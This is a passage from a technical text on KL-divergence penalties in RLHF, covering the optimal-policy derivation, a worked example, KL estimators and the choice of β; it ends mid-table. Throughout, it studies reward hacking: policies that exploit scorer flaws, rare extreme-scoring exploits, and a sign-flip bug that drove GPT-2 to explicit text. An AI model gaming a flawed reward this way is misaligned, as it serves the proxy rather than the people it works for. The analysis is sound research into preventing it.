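The same researchers found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then compared how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs what the rubric asks for. In every run, the signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The test used one training run per configuration, so the margin could be wider elsewhere. Because the signal depends on the rubric, it cannot reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

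Early stopping keeps the best version a run has produced but does not improve on it. Choosing a checkpoint is also a mild form of optimisation, because picking the highest of many held-out scores favours checkpoints that the held-out scorer rates too highly, just as best-of-n favours responses that the proxy rates too highly. A final comparison by people, on responses not used to make the choice, guards against this.

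## What a penalty for leaving the reference model does

Choosing a good checkpoint limits the damage after a run. Most RLHF recipes also limit it during training by including a penalty in the objective for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model multiplied by a coefficient, β. The optimal policy for this objective has an exact formula, so we can work out which failures the penalty can prevent.

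### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of response y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability and r(y) the proxy reward. The penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Lambert and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, both derive its optimum by rearranging it. Writing out the KL divergence puts everything under one sum:

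J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The values of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their sum. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z · π*(y) into the previous line leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

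Z does not depend on the policy, so training can change only the last term. Since KL divergence is never negative, the best policy is π*, which makes that term zero. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means moving the policy towards this one target.

The target distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A large β keeps these factors close to each other, so the target resembles the reference. When β is small, even modest differences in reward make some responses far more probable than others, relative to the reference.

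### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, a good answer with probability 0.099, and an answer that exploits a flaw in the scorer with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and their true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0, so the scorer is wrong about only one in a thousand of the reference model's responses.

With β = 0.1, the three products are 0.9 · e^5 = 133.6, 0.099 · e^8 = 295.1 and 0.001 · e^10 = 22.0. They add up to 450.7, so the exploit's share is 22.0/450.7, or about 5%. The table gives the optimum for several values of β.

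| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 33% | 0.9% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 65% | 4.9% | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 64% | 35% | 3.17 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 6.86 | 1.00 | under 0.01 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.68, near β = 0.085, where the exploit already makes up almost 8% of answers. A larger β makes the exploit rarer but also limits how much the good answer increases. The trainer wants to raise the good answer and suppress the exploit, but no value of β does both, because the faulty score is the only information in the objective that distinguishes them.

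At the optimum, every answer has the same reward after the penalty. For β = 0.1, that reward is 0.61. The penalty subtracts 0.39 from the exploit's reward and 0.19 from the good answer's. It adds 0.11 to the ordinary answer's reward because the policy gives that answer less often than the reference model does.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief given evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the revised belief. In the example, the reference odds of the exploit against the ordinary answer are 1 to 900. At β = 0.1, the difference in reward multiplies these odds by e^5, or about 148, raising them to about 1 to 6. According to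 *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces a modest revision, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward without a penalty is the wrong objective for a language model, even with a perfect scorer. If one response scores best, expected reward is highest when the model always writes that response. Better exploration doesn't help, because even a search of every possible text would lead to the same optimum. Korbak and colleagues cite losses of fluency and variety after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code.

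Korbak and colleagues argue that a spread of answers is useful even in translation, where only the best answer might seem to matter. They say that the spread carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that methods which sample several answers and compare them often do better than taking the single most probable one.

The argument changes when rewards are only 0 or 1, because many responses then tie for the best score. Dymetman points out that a policy that always repeats one correct answer earns as much as a policy that gives all of them, so the reward neither requires nor discourages a collapse. The penalty breaks the tie, and as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged.

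Korbak and colleagues doubt that RL is the right framework. Maximising reward without a KL term degrades the model, while some methods that are not equivalent to RL work about as well as penalised RL by minimising a divergence from a target distribution. They conclude that penalised RL succeeds because it also matches a target distribution. They concede that this account is of little help in choosing settings such as the penalty weight β.

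The Bayesian reading distinguishes runs that fail because the target distribution is wrong from runs that fail because training does not reach it. Bad rewards cause the first kind of failure, and better optimisation then makes the model worse. The target also exists independently of training, and Korbak and colleagues note that it can be approximated by discarding unacceptable samples from the original model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate RL for black-box agents.

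### Where the penalty came from

The first generative models trained with this penalty produced melodies and molecules. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a recurrent neural network trained to predict the next note of a melody and trained it further with rewards based on rules of music theory. They penalised KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for departing from a default way of acting.

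Jaques and colleagues reasoned that hand-written rewards can't be fully trusted, so the network should correct particular faults and otherwise keep what it had learned from real music. They also wanted varied output, but a simpler version that only added the log-probability from a copy of the original network to the reward had a deterministic optimal policy. Also subtracting the policy's own log-probability gives a KL divergence penalty, which includes a bonus for entropy. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than those of the original network. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the method to conversation, where the true reward is unknown and a policy can get worse by trivially exploiting a substitute for it.

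*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. One task was to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With a reward model trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred the tuned model's descriptive continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

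Ziegler and colleagues gave several purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task itself, because they asked labellers to judge style and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. These purposes need separate tests because a penalty can serve one and fail another.

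### Keeping the policy where the scorer is reliable

A reward model is most reliable near its training data, which usually resembles the reference model's output. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this by defining a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. In its terms, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

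One of Laidlaw and colleagues' cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence a larger number of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when everyone drives normally, but the two stop correlating when RL maximises speed. The same happens in the three-answer example, where the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.94 on the reference model's output. With β = 0.05, the true reward still drops from 0.529 to 0.515, which makes it reward hacking by their definition. β = 0.1 does not meet the definition, although one answer in twenty is an exploit.

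The penalty protects against a rare exploit less than the exploit's rarity suggests, because it depends on the logarithm of a probability. The exploit starts out 99 times rarer than the good answer, but becomes more likely than it once β falls below 0.2/ln 99, or 0.044. If the exploit were another thousand times rarer, this would still happen below 0.017. A trainer who finds no exploit in ten thousand reference samples therefore cannot be sure that a weak penalty will prevent one.

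Nor can a penalty improve the scorer's judgement within the distance it allows, which fits Gao and colleagues' comparison of penalised and unpenalised runs.

### Fluency and earlier skills

Strong evidence shows that the KL penalty keeps text readable. Without it, the policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained to score well on a sentiment classifier wrote gibberish. Two continuations of the same excerpt both contained the phrase "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus also produced gibberish, because an entropy bonus favours unlikely words of any kind, whereas the KL penalty favours words to which the reference model assigns high probability.

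In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) saw a collapse of this kind in a more recent 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on dialogue and programming. Without a constraint, the reward rose for a while and then dropped suddenly as the KL divergence spiked. A fixed penalty prevented the collapse but made the reward level off early.

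Fluent text can still have unacceptable content. Ziegler and colleagues found this when a bug flipped the sign of the reward in one of their runs. A flipped reward would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training favoured negative sentiment while keeping the text close to natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the model soon wrote only those, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

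The bug shows that the penalty depends little on meaning. The penalty compares probabilities, and a model trained on a large corpus of web pages and books can assign a reasonably high probability to a well-formed explicit passage. In this run the penalty made the outcome worse in one respect, because it kept the text coherent, while gibberish would have been useless but harmless. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting every labeller stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

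The penalty's effect on how well a model keeps earlier skills is harder to isolate. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of earlier skills closely followed the KL divergence between the initial and trained policies, with an R² of 0.96. They measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task, so a trainer could estimate forgetting without testing every old skill. This supports limiting KL divergence in general. But they also found that, compared with imitation training, RL tends to settle on solutions near its starting point anyway.

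Lambert also describes a study by Chu and colleagues that compared the two training methods on a navigation task whose directions used a different system from the one in training. RL raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation training reduced it to 1.3%. Some of the retention that people credit to the penalty may therefore come from training on the policy's own samples.

The penalty can also fail to preserve a model's existing skills. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, it added next-word training on pretraining text to the RL objective to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. This extra training protects the skills that the text exercises, whereas the KL penalty applies only to the prompts in the RL run.

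### Keeping answers varied

A KL penalty does contain a reward for variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π₀(y)

The first part is the policy's entropy and the second is the pull towards text that is probable under the reference. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because π* gives nonzero probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the reference. The formula does guarantee a nonzero probability, but it can be so small that the guarantee has almost no practical value. At β = 0.02 in the three-answer example, the policy gives the ordinary answer about once in 80 million samples.

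Training may also stop short of π*, and then the direction of the KL divergence matters. RLHF usually uses reverse KL, which puts the policy first. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, points out that a response with zero probability under the policy adds nothing to the KL sum, however common it was under the reference. The penalty comes only from the probability that moves to other responses. If the policy in the example always gave the ordinary answer, its KL divergence would be ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty for never giving the good answer would be about 0.01 points of reward.

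Repeating one exact text incurs a large penalty, because any particular long text is very improbable under the reference. Giving up an entire method incurs a much smaller one. If the reference solved a problem by geometry one time in ten and by algebra otherwise, a policy that dropped geometry and kept all its variety within algebra would again diverge from the reference by only 0.105 nats. A policy's wording can therefore stay varied during a run while its range of approaches shrinks.

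GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the trouble lies deeper, in the target itself. They compare two responses at the optimum:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. A learned reward model rarely gives two good answers the same score, so with a weak penalty the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on a single answer.

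When two responses earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as under the reference model. If one correct method is 15 times as common as another before training, it is still 15 times as common at the optimum, whatever the value of β. Lowering β to encourage exploration therefore can't make the rarer method as common as the other.

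This result and Dymetman's filtered model describe the same mathematics, and whether the outcome counts as collapse depends on the standard. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward response to have a high probability. By that standard, the target is already narrow if the reference model strongly favours one method. Compared with the reference model, however, the filtered model loses none of the variety among correct answers.

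Real runs often lose that variety too. Dymetman's explanation is that a neural network can only approximate the filtered model, and the objective then favours accuracy over variety. In a small example, three of five possible outputs are correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps almost the same balance among the correct outputs as the filtered model. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The second policy's accuracy is 0.05 higher and its divergence is 0.78 nats higher, so it gets the higher objective when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

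GX-Chen and colleagues propose repairing the target by changing the reward. In each batch, their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the responses above a quality threshold and picks the one most probable under the reference as an anchor. Each other response above the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the anchor under the reference. If one method is 15 times as probable as another under the reference and β = 0.1, the rarer one receives an extra 0.27. The target then gives both methods the same probability. In tests on language models and on models that generate molecules, MARA improved variety without a loss of quality.

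A trainer should be sure of the scorer before using this method. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8, the anchor is the good answer, and the method raises the exploit to the same probability. The exploit's share rises from 5% to 41%, and the true reward falls from 0.67 to 0.42. Without the method, the exploit's share was low mainly because the exploit was rare, and the method removes the effect of rarity for every answer that scores well. With a very small β, the method instead gives the higher true reward, because it stops the exploit from overtaking the good answer.

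*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the reward rather than the penalty. It divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, so common outcomes earn less. The paper argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so.

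### Rare outputs with extreme scores

KL divergence is an average over the policy's output, so it can be small even when a few responses are very unusual. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, under some conditions, a policy can earn an unlimited proxy reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true reward does not improve.

The outcome depends on how fast very high scores become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of an extreme value shrinks at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly. Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above t is 1/t², and a policy behaves like the reference except that it produces such responses with probability 10/t. These responses raise the policy's average score by more than 10 points.

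| Threshold t | Share of jackpot responses | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

As the extreme scores become rarer, the policy's gain does not shrink, while its KL divergence from the reference model falls almost to zero. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, the same policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats at a threshold of 1,000, and raising the threshold would not reduce it. When the extreme scores are scorer errors, the policy in the heavy-tailed case has no higher true reward than the reference model.

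Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality: if true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, it grows without bound as β approaches zero. This result depends on the independence assumption, which they doubt holds in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer.

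Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model followed roughly a bell curve. For random strings of tokens, it was unclear whether the larger model's scores had heavy tails. They also searched directly for token strings with very high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They therefore found no way for the catastrophe to occur with these reward models, and they infer that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

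The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training produces one depends on the optimiser, and Kwa and colleagues think that a run with a constant β would more likely drift far from the reference. They consider the danger greater when software adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a set value, because a policy can then gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and compensate by reducing the quality of its other responses.

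Their simplest remedy is to cap the reward, so that no answer can receive an arbitrarily large one. Pass-or-fail checkers have this cap built in. But a cap does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. In the three-answer example, the exploit scores 1.0, only 0.2 more than the good answer, and still takes over.

### Other ways to measure the distance

Reversing the KL divergence seems a natural way to prevent the loss of variety, because forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference might write. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy under this penalty has a different form, β π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ is slightly above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

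Forward KL does badly on the three-answer example. At β = 0.1 the exploit's share is 77%, compared with 5% under reverse KL. Forward KL penalises the policy for neglecting the reference model's usual answers, but hardly penalises it for making a rare answer common. The coefficients of the two penalties are not directly comparable, so a fairer test is to hold the exploit to 5% in both cases. This requires a β of about 0.42 with forward KL, and the true reward is then only 0.54, compared with 0.67 under reverse KL.

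Experiments have not shown forward KL to be the better choice either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and got better results from reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed.

Penalising forward KL from the reference is also different from fitting the policy to a chosen target by forward KL. Fitting does reward covering all the target's answers, and Dymetman recommends it for reaching the filtered model. Reverse KL from that model is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer, so it is useless as a training objective. However, forward KL requires samples from the target, which nobody has. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) works around this by matching the policy's probabilities to the target's within the responses the policy has sampled.

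For the problem of exploits, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference, while KL uses the logarithm of that ratio. It therefore penalises the policy far more for making a response much more common than it was under the reference. In the heavy-tailed case above, the jackpot policy's KL divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, but its chi-squared divergence stays near 100.

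The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows linearly with reward, rather than exponentially, and cannot fall below zero. With a coefficient of 0.015, the three-answer example gives 98% good answers and 1.7% exploits, for a true reward of 0.79. The KL version reaches a true reward of at most 0.68, whatever the value of β. The advantage depends on the exploit being rare under the reference model, and with a coefficient of 0.0001 or less, every answer is still an exploit.

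Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares their choices of action at each step. A slight change in steering, for instance, hardly alters those choices but can put a car in a different lane. They estimate the divergence between the occupancy measures with an extra network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

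A chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures can provably guarantee an improvement in true reward, and the penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates more strongly with true reward. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF, penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true reward than penalties on actions. The chi-squared penalty was also less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL and often reached a higher true reward.

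Penalising improbable behaviour more strongly can itself destabilise training when the reference policy puts nearly all its probability on a narrow range of actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which does not concern language models, varied the spread of a reference policy's actions while holding its average action fixed. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable or stopped making progress. A chi-squared penalty divides by the reference probability directly, so it may be even more prone to this problem.

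## Computing the penalty and choosing its strength

The KL divergence in the three-answer example is easy to calculate because the example lists every possible response. A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to sum over, so trainers estimate the divergence from the responses that the policy samples. They also have to decide where the estimate goes in the training code, because even an accurate estimate may not restrain the policy at all if it is in the wrong place.

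### Three estimators

KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses. To compute this log ratio for a sampled response, the software runs the response through both models and adds up the differences between their log-probabilities for each token.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares this simple estimate, k1, with two alternatives. If q is the reference probability of the sampled output divided by its policy probability, the three are

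k1 = −ln q

k2 = ½ (ln q)²

k3 = q − 1 − ln q

Suppose the policy gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The exact KL divergence is 0.144 nats.

| Estimator | If the sample is A (q = 0.5) | If the sample is B (q = 1.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

A single k1 sample can be negative, although KL divergence never is. Here k1 is negative for B because the policy produces B less often than the reference does. k2 is never negative, but its average is 12% too high. k3 adds q − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so it doesn't change the average, and it cancels much of the noise.

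The noise matters most when the two models are close. In Schulman's test on two bell curves with a divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, it was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, while k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute this as a general rule in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. When the policy almost never produces text that the reference often produces, q can be enormous and the variance of k3 can be infinite. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes reducing the noise through Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact average.

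### In the reward or in the loss

A trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as RLHF with PPO usually does, or add it to the loss, which the optimiser minimises, as GRPO does. The software treats an estimate in the reward as a fixed number that raises or lowers the reward for a response, but it differentiates the formula of an estimate in the loss.

Neither placement gives the full gradient in general. When the weights change, the estimate for each response changes, and so does the frequency with which the policy produces that response. For an estimator k with the right average, the gradient of the KL divergence is therefore

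∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ ln π(y)]

where E is the average over the policy's responses. Adding k to the loss supplies only the first term, and subtracting it from the reward supplies only the second.

In the example, the correct slope of the KL divergence with respect to A's logit is 0.275. The combinations give the following slopes.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
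| k1 | 0.275 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| k3 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

k1 works in the reward but has no average effect in the loss. The reference probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it disappears when the software differentiates k1. What remains is +0.5 when the sample is A and −0.5 when it is B, which is pure noise. k2, the estimator with the wrong average, gives exactly the right gradient in the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same expected gradient when the samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines two estimators by reporting the value of k3 while using the gradient of k2.

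GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which penalises a different divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that for a single choice the gradient of k3 is that of forward KL, KL(π₀‖π). They call the regularisation incidental because it comes entirely from the noise-cancelling term q − 1. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but scales the penalty's strength by that constant. A policy trained this way would settle at the forward-KL optimum, which in the three-answer example contained far more exploits than the intended optimum.

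Liu and colleagues point out that the correct gradient weight on a sampled response is −ln q, where q is the response's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Using k3 in the loss gives a weight of 1 − q instead. The two nearly agree when q is close to 1. If the policy makes an answer 990 times as common as it was under the reference, the correct weight is 6.9, but the k3 weight can never exceed 1. If an answer becomes 50 times rarer, the correct weight is −3.9 and the k3 weight is −49. The penalty is therefore weak against a rare exploit that becomes common, and it occasionally produces a huge update when the policy samples a response that has become much rarer.

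Subtracting k3 from the reward can push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the reference gives two answers probability 0.5 each, and the policy now gives them 0.99 and 0.01. k3 is 0.19 for the common answer and 45 for the rare one, so the policy loses far more reward for the rare answer and learns to give it even less often. Subtracting k1 instead correctly raises the reward for the rare answer.

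### Effects on later tokens

In long responses, an early token also affects the divergence of everything that follows. An opening word may be almost equally probable under the policy and the reference model but lead to text that is improbable under the reference. Tang and Munos show that a loss that treats each token separately misses this effect, even if the gradient for each token is correct. The full gradient weights each token by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response.

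Applying k3 to whole responses is risky because q is then the product of all the token ratios. If the reference gives a response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the policy does, q is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) rejects k3 for this reason in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel. K2 gave stable learning in a comparison of all three estimators on Sudoku.

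### What happened in experiments

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a problem with 100 actions. When they tried to minimise the KL divergence alone, using k1 in the loss increased the divergence, probably because noise moved the policy at random. Using k3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the policy trained with k3 in the loss converged on the forward-KL optimum.

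They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 mathematics problems. With β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL divergence as using the correct gradient, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. The choice mattered much more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL divergence. The smaller model made little progress with k3 in the loss, did better with the correct token-level gradient, and did best with the full gradient for whole responses.

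*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences in ordinary RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mathematics dataset, used a program to check the answers, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Subtracting k3 from the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every setting except 0.1, while Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1.

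k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were both stable, but k1 produced better models. At β = 0.05, its advantage for Qwen was 6% in relative terms on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the pattern reversed, with gains of 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. In another test, they put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, and this also beat k3 in the loss alone.

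An inactive penalty does not always destabilise a run. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with β = 0.5 and found that using k1 in the loss had almost the same effect as using no penalty. When used in the loss, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made rewards and response lengths less variable. Together these studies support k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss as the default. They also explain why so many GRPO runs have succeeded with k3, which does restrain the policy and behaves almost correctly when the policy is close to the reference.

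### Samples from an older policy

These gradients assume that the samples come from the current policy. If a run takes several gradient steps on one batch, the later steps use samples from the old policy, and the penalty needs an importance ratio, the current policy's probability of a sample divided by the old policy's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO's penalty omits this ratio.

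*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, fixes this by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio in the loss. The gradient changes even on the first step, when the ratio is exactly 1, because the software also differentiates the ratio, which adds the missing second term. In the two-answer example, the slope rises from 0.250 to the correct 0.275. DeepSeek's researchers attribute noisy updates to the uncorrected k3, particularly when a token has become much less probable than under the reference. These updates, they report, accumulate and degrade the policy's samples.

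### Published values of β

Recent experiments have used very different values of β, even for similar tasks.

| Training | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos, mathematics | Match with the known answer | 0.001 |
| Shah and colleagues, arithmetic puzzles with samples from older policies | Answer checker | 0.005 |
| Shah and colleagues, mathematics | Answer checker | 0.05 to 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | Answer checker and format check | 0.5 |
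| OLMo-2-7B run described by Lambert | Verifiable reward | 0 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, mathematics | Rule-based reward | Weak or zero; no number given |

Not all of these values came from a search for the best one. Liu and colleagues, for instance, chose one β to compare estimators. DeepSeek's researchers found that different domains need different penalty strengths. Their general tasks used a rubric-based judge, which is easier to exploit than a mathematics checker.

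Lambert reports that open-instruct, an open training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in its loss, and that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use no penalty. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

### Adjusting β during a run

Ziegler and colleagues did not fix β in their early work on GPT-2. They chose a target KL divergence and used a controller that changes β according to

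e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence falls below the target, β decreases. Lambert notes that with this adjustment, runs with different random seeds end at about the same KL divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

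The controller needs at least 35 updates to double β, so it can correct gradual drift but not one destructive update. The original PPO paper described a faster version that doubled or halved β. With adaptive control, the trainer still has to choose a target divergence, which depends on the scorer and the task just as β does. As Kwa and colleagues warned, holding the average divergence steady doesn't prevent rare, extreme exploits.

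The target must also specify whether it applies per token or per response. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) used a learned reward model and an adaptive penalty with a target of 6.0 nats per token. Over a 100-token response, that would allow 600 nats, whereas a target of 6 nats for the whole response would allow an average of only 0.06 per token. Lambert reports that most current recipes have gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty.

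### Sweeping β against a held-out score

The most direct way to choose β is to train the same model with several values, spaced by factors of about three or ten, and compare the runs on a score not used in training. The comparison should use each run's best checkpoint rather than its last, because a weakly penalised run may peak early and then decline.

If the best result is at the edge of the range, the sweep has not found the optimum. Both of Shah and colleagues' stable methods did best at low β, which suggests values below 0.05 were worth testing. On a task of predicting the inputs or outputs of programs, their best run had no penalty. Both tasks had exact checkers, so these results are weak evidence about the best β for a learned reward model.

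### Why β does not transfer between runs

The optimal policy depends on reward divided by β, so if all rewards are multiplied by 10, β must be too to keep the same optimum. But GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the penalty is in the loss, this strengthens the reward signal but not the penalty. If one answer in four is correct, the standard deviation is 0.43, so β has the effect of 0.43β on the original reward scale. If one in 64 is correct, the effect is only 0.12β. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts that the policy almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

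A penalty summed over tokens grows with response length. Suppose the policy differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token. With β = 0.05, the summed penalty is 0.05 for a 100-token response and 5 for a 10,000-token response, which is far more than a correct answer earns if the maximum reward is 1. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, so it would be 0.0005 at either length. A β that works with one convention may be hundreds or thousands of times too large or too small with the other.

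The effect of a given β also depends on the estimator and on whether it is placed in the reward or the loss. In the two-answer example, k3 in the reward gives about a tenth of the intended slope, and k1 in the loss gives none. A published β is therefore useful only together with the reward scale, the estimator, its placement, and the way the code combines tokens.

### Coding errors and their symptoms

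Mistakes in the penalty rarely stop the program, so trainers have to recognise them from the run's behaviour.

| Error | Likely symptom |
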